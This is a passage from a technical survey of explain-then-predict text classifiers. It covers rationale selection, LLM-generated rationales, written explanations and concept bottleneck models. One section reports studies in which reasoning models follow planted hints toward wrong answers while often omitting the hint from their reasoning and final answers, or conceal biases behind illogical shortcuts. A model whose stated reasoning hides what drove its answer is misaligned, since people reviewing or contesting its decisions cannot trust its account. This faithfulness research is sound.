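FRESH's main advantage is stability. On SST, jointly trained models scored anywhere from 0.47 to 0.84 depending on the seed, while FRESH with attention stayed within two points. The best jointly trained model beat the best FRESH model there, so joint training can find better selections, but not reliably. FRESH still scores nine points lower than a model that reads the full text on SST, where sentences average 17 words and the predictor sees only three or four of them.

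Joint training also needed a search over twenty settings of the length and coherence penalties, which FRESH doesn't have. Many of the jointly trained models selected either the whole text or none of it. To allow a comparison, the researchers cut the models' rationales to the target length at test time, which may have given the predictors input unlike what they were trained on and lowered their scores.

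Bastings and colleagues' HardKuma model did even worse with BERT, averaging 0.59 on SST and ranging from 0.19 to 0.80 on AG News. Jain and colleagues suggest that blanking out word vectors may disturb a transformer when training adjusts only its top layers, as it did in their experiments.

The choice of scoring method also affects accuracy. Attention beat gradients by 13 points on SST but lost by three on MultiRC. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) tried several other scoring methods with FRESH and also found that accuracy varied between them. With one of these, DeepLift, the predictor reached a macro F1 of 97.1 on Yelp reviews, against 96.9 for the full text.

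The developer also has to choose the rationale length. Jain and colleagues based it on the average length of the human rationales in datasets that had them. For Movie Reviews they used 30 percent of the text, which is close to the average for the thoroughly marked test reviews (31 percent) but far above that for the training reviews (9 percent). A developer without human rationales would have to guess the length or tune it for accuracy.

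### What people can do with these rationales

To see whether the selected words make sense to people, Jain and colleagues showed rationales from 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC items to workers on Mechanical Turk. Three workers chose a label for each rationale, and the majority label counted as the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the rationale was a single unbroken passage.

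| Source of the passage | Movie Reviews | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 99 | 87 |
| FRESH | 92 | 69 |
| Lei and colleagues | 88 | 57 |
| Random choice | 84 | 65 |

FRESH's passages from film reviews are informative, but so is almost any long passage from a review. On MultiRC, FRESH beat random passages by only four items in a hundred, and human rationales beat FRESH by eighteen. Yet the predictor's macro F1 there was within two points of the full-text classifier's. This suggests that BERT can use cues that people don't recognise as evidence, such as words shared between the passage and the answer.

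Workers found unbroken passages much easier to read than scattered words, with average ratings of 3.7 and 2.5 out of 5 on MultiRC. But the predictor often does slightly better with scattered words, which *Enjoy the Salience* (2021) confirmed in later experiments with FRESH. A developer may therefore have to give up some accuracy for readability.

FRESH can also combine pseudo-rationales with human ones. Jain and colleagues trained a separate selector with human rationales for 0, 20, 50 or 100 percent of the training texts. The human rationales raised macro F1 slightly on Evidence Inference but not on MultiRC. They helped Lei and colleagues' design considerably on Evidence Inference, although its results still varied between random seeds. FRESH probably gained less because its word scores already gave the selector a usable target. But the researchers measured only label performance in this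 experiment, and human rationales may have made the selected passages more sensible without changing the labels.

### A few marked texts and many unmarked ones

A model can also learn from a small set of human rationales and then produce more. In *Self-training with Few-shot Rationalization*, Bhat, Sordoni and Mukherjee (2021) used 100 texts per class with labels and human rationales, and treated the rest of the training set as if it had neither. A BERT model, the teacher, first learns from the annotated texts to predict both the label and the rationale. It then predicts labels and rationales for the remaining texts, and a second model, the student, trains on those predictions. The student becomes the next teacher, trains again on the human-annotated texts, and the cycle repeats.

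The teacher's mistakes would soon spread through this cycle, so the student gives more weight to labels and words the teacher was confident about. Its objective also includes three terms for rationale quality. The first rewards the student for reaching the teacher's label when it sees only the rationale, and the second rewards it for being as uncertain as possible when it sees only the other words. The third penalises long or scattered selections. In a test on Movie Reviews, a version with only the first term selected 93 percent of the human-marked words, but mainly because it selected nearly everything. Only 22 percent of the words it selected were in the human rationales.

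The table compares the teacher's approach without self-training, the full method, and the same BERT model trained on every human rationale in the dataset. BoolQ is the set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles. Scores are out of 100.

| Dataset | Label F1: few marked texts | Label F1: with self-training | Label F1: all texts marked | Token F1: few marked texts | Token F1: with self-training | Token F1: all texts marked |
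|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 82 | 86 | 93 | 18 | 21 | 41 |
| e-SNLI | 61 | 67 | 90 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| FEVER | 70 | 74 | 91 | 15 | 51 | 80 |
| BoolQ | 56 | 61 | 65 | 16 | 18 | 50 |
| Evidence Inference | 41 | 43 | 54 | 30 | 19 | 51 |

Self-training raised label F1 on every dataset, by two to six points, but its effect on the rationales varied much more. On FEVER, token F1 rose from 15 to 51 with 200 marked claims, compared with about 98,000 for full supervision. On Evidence Inference, it fell from 30 to 19. More annotation didn't reliably improve the rationales. When Bhat and colleagues used a quarter of the FEVER training set as marked texts, token F1 was 39, lower than with 200 claims.

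On most datasets, the rationales also began to drift after about ten rounds, even where label accuracy was still improving. Stopping when the rationale loss on validation texts gets worse addresses this, but it requires human rationales for those texts. The validation sets in the study contain between 200 and 9,800 texts, so the method can require annotating well over 100 texts per class.

The finished model is not an explain-then-predict classifier, because it reads the full text when it predicts the label. Bhat and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a poor rationale then does less harm to label accuracy. As in UNIREX, the extra terms don't guarantee that the label depends on the highlighted words. A developer could train a separate predictor on the student's masks to provide that guarantee, but the masks have a token F1 of around 20, so the predictor would often receive the wrong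 evidence. The teacher in Dai and Goebel's REKD, by contrast, learns its selections from labels alone and passes them to a smaller explain-then-predict model.

### Asking a language model to mark the words

Large language models can mark words when instructed to, without training for the task. For ExpNet, published in *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (January 2026) needed word-level rationales for SST-2 and for CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, but neither dataset had any for training. Mihaila first tested several language models and prompts on HateXplain by comparing the words the models chose with that dataset's human rationales.

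Mihaila then wrote new prompts for SST-2 and CoLA, using 30 human-marked examples for each, tried seven versions and kept the best. For each text, the language model had to predict the label, highlight the words that justify it and briefly explain the choice. The table gives F1 against the human-marked words for three language models.

| Language model | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.69 | 0.81 |
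| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.37 |

These figures come from very small samples that were also used to choose the prompt, so they probably overstate how well the models agree with people. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well agree with people more often. On SST-2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 77 percent of the human-marked words, but 42 percent of the words it marked were not in the human rationales.

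Mihaila then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet mark rationales in the training texts and discarded the texts it labeled incorrectly. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* similarly requests rationales for film-review sentences only after a correct label. This filter removes arguments for the wrong class, but it also removes difficult texts, so the selector trains on fewer of the texts where evidence is hardest to find. The cost of using the model limited SST-2 to about 6,000 training texts, and CoLA contributed 2,426.

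ExpNet uses these masks to train an explainer for an existing BERT classifier, which doesn't change during this training. For each word, ExpNet takes 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer and passes them through a small network that estimates whether a person would mark the word. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two datasets at a time and tested it on the third.

HateXplain is the clearest test of machine-made masks, because all its training rationales came from Claude. ExpNet reached a token F1 of 0.473 against human rationales, compared with 0.396 for the best of twelve earlier explanation methods. On CoLA it reached 0.468, but with a margin of error of 0.079, and random selection scored 0.387. All twelve earlier methods did worse than random on CoLA. The reference rationales for CoLA and SST-2 may also favour ExpNet, because the appendix says that annotators verified rationales generated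 by a language model.

ExpNet's highlights are plausible by design, since it learns to imitate people. They are weak evidence of how BERT reached its label, because BERT still reads the whole text and ExpNet never tests whether the highlighted words affected BERT's prediction. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used the same annotation procedure with Claude Sonnet 4.5, also for a post-hoc explainer.

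### Training a predictor on the language model's selection

A language model can also replace the selector in the finished system. Nirmal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) describe one such system, SHIELD, in *Towards Interpretable Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Model-extracted Rationales*. SHIELD is modelled on FRESH. GPT-3.5 lists the words and phrases in a post that promote hatred, and a classifier uses the list to decide whether the post is hateful.

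On HateXplain, the words that GPT-3.5 and humans both selected made up 60 percent of all the words in either selection and 99 percent of the shorter selection, so one selection was usually contained almost entirely in the other. The classifier also receives a vector computed from the whole post, which Nirmal and colleagues added because the context might matter. They describe the system as faithful by construction, like FRESH, but FRESH's guarantee depends on leaving that context out. The prompt also tells GPT-3.5 to answer "non-hateful" if it finds nothing, so even without the full post, an empty list would reveal how GPT-3.5 classified the post.

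The system in *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (Gupta, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to the original design. It uses the report an investigator writes at the scene to predict whether the death was a suspected overdose. Experts had defined signs to look for, such as powder at the scene or a history of opioid use, but nobody had marked the sentences that mention them. So three open-weight language models, with between 27 and 70 billion parameters, judged whether each sentence mentioned each sign, and the majority answer was used. For the 18 signs with reported results, a 40-sentence report would require 2,160 judgements across the three models.

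A much smaller model then learned to reproduce the majority's choices, so the large models are not needed for new reports. The sentences it selects go to a predictor. The researchers tried two language models as the predictor, each with about eight billion parameters. The table gives macro F1 on 927 test reports.

| Input to the predictor | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0.811 | 0.766 |
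| Selected sentences only | 0.778 | 0.765 |
| Full report and selected sentences | 0.829 | 0.831 |

Only the version in the middle row is an explain-then-predict classifier. It scored 3.3 points lower than a predictor with the full report when using Llama, but only 0.1 lower when using Qwen3, so Gupta and colleagues' description of it as significantly worse fits only Llama. Both versions scored higher than an existing rule-based system, which reached 0.721 and needs experts to fill in the signs by hand. The most accurate system adds the full report back and so gives up the guarantee.

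Because the large models look for particular signs, rather than for sentences that support the label, they don't have to decide whether the death was an overdose before they choose. Their selections should therefore reveal less about the label than a human rationale for "overdose" would. Experts can also correct the selection before the predictor uses it. In one case, the selector gave the predictor only the statements that no illicit drugs were found and that the family knew of no drug use, and the predictor wrongly ruled out an overdose. An expert who knew the report could have added the missing evidence.

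The three language models often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.36, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lowest, at 0.17, for a history of prescription medication, and the small model initially had an F1 score of zero on that sign. After experts reviewed the selections and the researchers included their corrections, the score on that sign rose to 0.32 and the overall score rose from 0.60 to 0.68. Disagreement between the language models can thus show where expert review is most useful.

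### Agreement with people and price per text

Language models have also been compared with people on other kinds of highlighting. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had models mark translation errors, propaganda techniques and faults in automatically written texts. The models agreed only moderately with skilled human annotators, but made errors about as often as skilled crowd workers, at a fraction of the cost. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), two rounds of human annotation of translation errors overlapped with an F1 of 0.45, and four language models reached 0.30 or 0.31 against the human rounds. These tasks are probably harder than marking sentiment, but a model's score against human rationales is still hard to interpret without knowing what a second person would score.

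*Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (2026) reports the cost of marking opinions and what they refer to. Several language models mark each sentence, and the best of them settles disagreements. This costs $0.017 to $0.036 per sentence, compared with about $0.55 for one pass by a crowd worker. At these rates, 6,000 sentences would cost $100 to $220 instead of $3,300. Long documents cost more, but the saving is larger if the human alternative is a specialist.

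| Source of the masks | Human labour | Models to train | Agreement with human rationales | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRESH (Jain and colleagues) | Class labels | Two, or three with a separate selector | No word-by-word score; from its passages, people labelled 92% of film reviews and 69% of MultiRC items correctly | Accuracy depends on the scoring method; passages barely better than random on MultiRC |
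| Self-training (Bhat and colleagues) | 100 labelled and marked texts per class, plus validation texts | Teacher and student, over 10 to 15 rounds | Token F1 of 0.15 to 0.51 | Rationales drift; the label depends on the full text |
| Language model marking words (Mihaila) | Class labels and 30 marked examples per dataset | A classifier and a small explainer | F1 of 0.69 on SST-2 and 0.81 on CoLA for the language model's marks | Filter removes difficult texts; highlights needn't reflect the classifier |
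| Language models marking sentences (Gupta and colleagues) | Labels, a list of signs and expert corrections | Selector and predictor | No human-marked sentences to compare with | Language models disagree; missed evidence leads to wrong labels |

For sentiment and news topics, FRESH is the obvious first choice because it needs neither marked texts nor penalty tuning. Language models are more promising where people can describe in advance what counts as evidence, as with the overdose reports. With either method, the developer still needs some human rationales for testing.

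## Explanations written in words before the label

Some labels depend on a fact the text doesn't state, such as that holding a stick means using one's hands. For these tasks, the first network can write a sentence of explanation, and the second can predict the label from that sentence. The sentence may use words that aren't in the text, and may even describe the text incorrectly.

### A sentence in place of a selection

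Camburu and colleagues built e-SNLI on an existing collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair is labeled entailment if the first sentence implies the second, contradiction if the first rules out the second, and neutral otherwise. The 6,325 annotators, recruited on Mechanical Turk, saw the pairs with their correct labels. They highlighted the words that mattered, then wrote an explanation using at least half of those words. They also had to use other words, because an explanation should state how the highlighted words are connected.

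Many annotators used templates such as "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]". Camburu and colleagues searched for these with a program and re-annotated the 11 percent of explanations that matched. The final error rate, estimated from a sample of 1,000, was 9.6 percent. For entailment it was 19.6 percent, partly because annotators often gave one reason where the pair needed several.

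The explain-then-predict model consists of two separately trained networks. Suppose the first sentence in a pair describes a man leaning over a pickup truck and the second describes a man touching a truck. The first network should write that leaning over the truck implies touching it. The second network receives only this explanation and should output "entailment".

The second network got 96.8 percent of the labels right when it received human explanations, but at most 81.7 percent with explanations from the first network, so the generated explanations were the main source of error. A model that predicted the label from the pair and then wrote an explanation reached 84.0 percent, so predicting from the explanation alone lowered accuracy by about two points. However, 64 percent of the explain-then-predict model's explanations were correct, compared with 35 percent for the model that predicted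 first. Both percentages count only the correctly labelled pairs in a sample of 100 test pairs. The comparison somewhat favours the explain-then-predict model, because Camburu and colleagues chose the other model's settings for label accuracy alone.

They concluded that a correct label from this model deserves more trust because it is probably based on the right reasons. Kumar and Talukdar (2020) disagree in *NILE*. The first network must already have determined the correct label to write an explanation of it. Human explanations also tend to have a different form for each label, so the second network can predict the label from the form without using the content.

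An example from Camburu and colleagues' results fits this objection. One sentence describes a doctor and her assistant looking through medical manuals, and the other describes a man eating a sandwich. An explain-then-predict model wrote that a person cannot be looking "at a medical and a book" at the same time. This explains nothing, but the model still predicted the correct label, contradiction, presumably because annotators usually write sentences of the form "a person cannot do both" for that label. The model can learn this code for the label from the annotators' habits, whereas a selector trained on labels alone has to develop its own.

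### One explanation for each possible label

Kumar and Talukdar's system, NILE, has three networks that write explanations, one for each label. Each network always writes an explanation supporting its own label, so the entailment network supports entailment even if the pair is a contradiction. A further network reads all three explanations and scores the labels. Since every pair comes with one explanation of each form, the form no longer reveals which label the system will predict, and the scoring network has to rely on how believable each explanation is. For example, if the entailment network can produce nothing better than "A dog is a cat", that counts as evidence for contradiction.

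Kumar and Talukdar tested one version that scores only the explanations and another that also uses the sentence pair. The table shows the percentage of correct labels on pairs like those in training (SNLI) and on pairs from a more varied collection not used in training (MNLI).

| Model | What the label stage receives | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camburu and colleagues' design, rebuilt | One explanation | 86.2 | 56.1 |
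| NILE, explanations only | Three explanations | 88.1 | 61.3 |
| NILE, full version | Three explanations and the pair | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Label first, explanation afterwards | The pair | 91.5 | 79.3 |

NILE's accuracy drops by about three points on familiar sentence pairs and twelve on unfamiliar ones when its label stage is given only the explanations and not the pair. The networks that write the explanations probably do worse on unfamiliar pairs, and a predictor without the pair can't check the explanations against it.

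Once the label stage can read the pair, it may stop using the explanations. To check this, Kumar and Talukdar replaced each explanation with one written for a different pair but arguing for the same label. Without special training, accuracy fell only from 91.6 to 89.6 percent, so the content of the explanations hardly mattered. They then trained the network to give mismatched explanations lower scores. After this training, the same swap cut accuracy from 91.2 to 31.6 percent, about what guessing among three labels would give, because the explanation now had to fit the pair. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that the network may have learned other shortcuts, which would need separate tests.

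### Which examples can train which network

The order of the two steps also determines how much data each network can learn from. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, start from the probability that a model gives to a label y and an explanation e for a text x. It can be split in two ways:

p(y, e | x) = p(e | x) × p(y | x, e) (explain, then predict)

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) × p(e | x, y) (predict, then explain)

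Both factors in the first line contain e, so training either one requires examples with explanations. In the second line, p(y | x) needs only texts and labels. If a developer has 1,000 examples with labels and explanations and another 50,000 with labels only, the factors in the first line can be trained on only the 1,000, while p(y | x) can be trained on all 51,000.

| Order | Examples for the first network | Examples for the second network |
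|---|---|---|
| Explain, then predict | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Predict, then explain | 51,000 | 1,000 |

A predictor that sees the explanation without the text, p(y | e), is no better off, because it also needs examples with explanations.

The developer can make up for the shortage by training the writing network on the 1,000 explained examples and then using it to write explanations for all 51,000 texts. The predictor trains on these explanations. Jang and Lukasiewicz tested all three arrangements with the same language model, T5-base, on e-SNLI and the five-choice version of CoS-E. The table gives label accuracy in percent.

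| Dataset and share of explanations used | Explain, then predict | Same, with machine-written explanations | Predict, then explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, 10% | 83.9 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| e-SNLI, 30% | 87.1 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| e-SNLI, 100% | 89.2 | 90.3 | 90.8 |
| CoS-E, 30% | 43.7 | 55.3 | 57.7 |
| CoS-E, 100% | 46.9 | 55.9 | 57.7 |

Models that predict the label before writing an explanation consistently perform best, but training the predictor on machine-written explanations closes most of the gap. This training helps even when every example has a human explanation, because a predictor trained on human explanations receives machine-written ones in use. Predictors trained on human rationales have the same mismatch.

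Training time was nearly the same for both orders, since each trains two networks of the same size. Generating explanations for the roughly 549,000 pairs in the e-SNLI training set took more than four extra hours. Jang and Lukasiewicz consider this a disadvantage of explain-then-predict models, but at that speed, the 50,000 texts in the example above would take a little over twenty minutes.

Their comparison measures accuracy and the quality of the explanations' wording, but not whether the explanation influenced the label, which is a more serious limitation. An explanation written after the label cannot have influenced it. The argument also assumes that the writing network learns by imitating given explanations. A selector trained only on labels is instead rewarded for choices that lead to the right label. Reinforcement learning can train a writing network the same way, so examples with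 only labels are enough to train both steps, though the training is harder.

### When the predictor can still read the text

In Camburu and colleagues' model and the explanations-only version of NILE, the text can affect the label only through the written explanation, so two texts with the same explanation get the same label. This exclusion guarantee is weaker than the one for models that select words from the text, because a written explanation may misdescribe the text, while selected words at least occur in it. The full version of NILE and Jang and Lukasiewicz's explain-then-predict models lose the guarantee because they also give the predictor the text.

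The same is true of a language model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The model writes the reasoning and the label in a single pass, and it can use both the reasoning and the original text when it produces the label. In the notation above, it computes p(e | x) and then p(y | x, e). When classifying the film review from the earlier sections, it might write about "tedious" and "mess" while its answer depends partly on "but". Researchers therefore have to measure how much the written reasoning determined the answer.

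### Measuring whether the reasoning reflects the answer

Researchers often test these explanations by adding something to the input that can change the model's answer, then checking whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave twelve openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint cited a Stanford professor, and another claimed that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

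Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of the cases overall, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. They acknowledged hints from an illicitly obtained answer key 79 percent of the time, a professor's opinion 54 percent of the time, and their own supposed earlier answer 36 percent of the time. Model size had little to do with the score. Young cites earlier tests by Chen and colleagues in 2025 that found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

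These percentages depend heavily on the method. For DeepSeek-R1, Young obtained 74.8 percent, almost twice the earlier figure, and attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second scoring procedure, which began with a keyword search, raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. The rate for the professor hint rose from 54 to 97 percent, because a keyword search matches any mention of the professor, even if the reasoning then gives a different basis for the answer.

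Users who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rougher keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5 percent of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6 percent of the time. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but a simpler explanation may be that a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the premise of such tests and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead the model to construct an argument for option C, and that argument might then lead it to answer C. The reasoning would have determined the answer even though it left out the hint that prompted it. However, the omitted hint may be what matters most to someone contesting a decision.

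Reasoning can also be unfaithful without artificial, planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models answering ordinary questions sometimes gave reasoning that concealed systematic biases or relied on clearly illogical shortcuts. Models trained to reason at length did this less often than others, but still did it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that the final answer tended to be less faithful to the reasoning when the model was less certain of that answer, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. Unfaithfulness had no consistent relation to whether the answer was correct, so a developer can't use accuracy to check whether the reasoning is faithful.

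Most of this evidence comes from exam-style questions. Results may differ for text classification, particularly when a model can recognise the label without intermediate steps.

### Whether reasoning improves the labels

*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared direct answers with six ways of reasoning before answering, on five classification datasets and without task-specific training. The table gives macro F1 for the five larger models with direct answers and with long reasoning of up to 2,048 tokens. AG News tests topic classification, SST-2 tests sentiment, and iSarcasmEval tests sarcasm detection in tweets labelled by the people who wrote them.

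| Model | AG News: direct | AG News: reasoning | SST-2: direct | SST-2: reasoning | iSarcasmEval: direct | iSarcasmEval: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 | 87.7 | 95.3 | 95.8 | 75.0 | 79.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.5 | 86.3 | 94.0 | 94.9 | 53.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.3 | 84.9 | 94.4 | 94.6 | 67.0 | 66.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 84.8 | 87.0 | 94.7 | 93.9 | 56.4 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-Max | 87.9 | 88.2 | 94.8 | 95.4 | 61.9 | 61.1 |

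Reasoning changes sentiment scores by less than a point in either direction. On sarcasm, it raises the score by more than ten points for two models and slightly lowers it for two others. This difference between the tasks makes sense if detecting sarcasm requires comparing what a tweet literally states with what its author probably means, while recognizing "tedious mess" as negative does not.

Guo and colleagues' efficiency scores imply that on the sarcasm data, long reasoning used about 5 times as many tokens as a direct answer for GPT-5.2 and about 15 times as many for DeepSeek-V3.2. Methods that sample several chains of reasoning or search through branching ones often used 10 to 100 times as many. A branching search also lowered the score of GPT-4o mini, a small model, from 82.8 to 48.0 on AG News.

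For topics and ordinary sentiment, reasoning seldom improves accuracy enough to justify using it, and its value as an explanation is uncertain. It is more promising for irony and sarcasm, although developers should test their particular model first. The benchmark covers only models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may gain more or less from reasoning.

### A thousand written explanations instead of ten thousand

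When a classification task needs reasoning, developers often start by training the model on explanations written by people. Writing an explanation takes more effort than marking words, so it matters how many are needed. Pang, Cao and Luo studied this question in *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), using a task from financial auditing. The model has to decide whether two numbers from company documents refer to the same fact, such as a company's treasury shares at the end of a particular year.

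Eight annotators wrote explanations for 10,000 examples, and two financial experts checked them. Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, first learned to imitate these explanations, then underwent reinforcement learning on 100,000 examples that had only labels. It wrote sixteen responses to each question, and training reinforced those that ended in the correct label. The factorisation argument does not cover this second stage, which improves written explanations without giving the model any to imitate.

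| Explanations used in the first stage | Accuracy on annual reports | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (reinforcement learning only) | 89.1 | 77.1 |
| 1,000 human-written | 91.8 | 82.3 |
| 1,000 human-written, a quarter made incorrect | 91.7 | 82.6 |
| 10,000 human-written | 92.3 | 83.2 |
| 1,000 written by a language model | 92.2 | 83.6 |

Before the second stage, reinforcement learning, F1 was 59.4 with 10,000 explanations and 49.1 with 1,000. After it, the additional 9,000 explanations raised accuracy by only half a point. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model mainly needs to learn the procedure of finding each number, working out what it refers to, matching the names and dates, and comparing.

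The explanations in the last row come from PARO, a method that replaces the human annotators with a larger model, Qwen3-235B. The model receives a description of the procedure and two human-written examples. It doesn't receive the correct label, because it might then justify that label without following the procedure. On a second task, sorting bank transactions into 62 categories, training on 1,000 PARO explanations gave 88.2 percent accuracy, compared with 87.9 percent for 1,000 human ones. Training on the larger model's unguided reasoning gave 85.7 percent.

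The method reduces annotation but requires a lot of computation. Generating sixteen responses to each of 100,000 questions produces 1.6 million responses in a single pass, and Pang and colleagues trained on 24 high-end graphics processors. The method also still needs a label for each of the 100,000 questions. Pang and colleagues expect similar results on other tasks that follow a fixed procedure, in which they include sentiment and topic classification, but they tested only the two financial tasks.

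In the third row of the table, corrupting a quarter of the explanations made no real difference to accuracy, so accurate labels are poor evidence that a model's written reasons are correct. The finished model reads the whole text when it answers, and Pang and colleagues didn't test whether its answers depend on the explanations it writes.

### Scores on named concepts

Concept bottleneck models first score a text on a list of concepts, then predict the label from those scores. The scores serve as the explanation in place of free text, and the concepts are more general than the words of the input. A film review might get 0.9 for "good acting", 0.1 for "good pacing" and 0.2 for "coherent plot", and a simple final stage would use these scores to output "negative". A user can change a score and see exactly how that affects the label, which is much harder to do with a free-text explanation.

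In *Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* (2025), Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues present CLARITY, a model that selects a short stretch of the text, converts it into concept scores between 0 and 1, and predicts the label from those scores. To measure a concept's influence, they set its score to 0 or 1 and record how the probability of each label changes. They report competitive accuracy on five datasets, with particularly good results on DBpedia, a collection sorted by topic.

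Words that CLARITY does not select can still influence its concept scores, because it computes those scores from vectors that an encoder such as DistilBERT has already produced from the full text. An optional connection also carries the encoder's output directly to the final stage, bypassing the concepts. Without that connection, the three-stage design guarantees that the label depends only on the concept scores.

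How informative the scores are depends on where the concepts come from. In the original image models, people defined the concepts in advance, which requires expertise and annotated examples. According to Bailleux and colleagues' survey of later work, Text Bottleneck Models use a large language model to propose the concepts, and CT-CBM uses small language models to generate concept labels. CLARITY learns its concepts during training. Its objective rewards accurate labels, short and unbroken selections, and concepts that differ from one another, but it doesn't tie scores to human definitions. A person therefore has to work out afterwards what a score of 0.9 on the seventh concept means, and the concept may have no simple name.

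Concepts that people or language models define in advance are easier to understand, but the list may omit something the label depends on. If the label depends on humour and no concept covers it, the model can lose accuracy or encode humour in the exact value of another score, such as "good acting". A final stage that treats 0.71 differently from 0.74 can then use much more information than that concept's name conveys. Rounding the scores to yes or no would limit this but would also discard real differences of degree.
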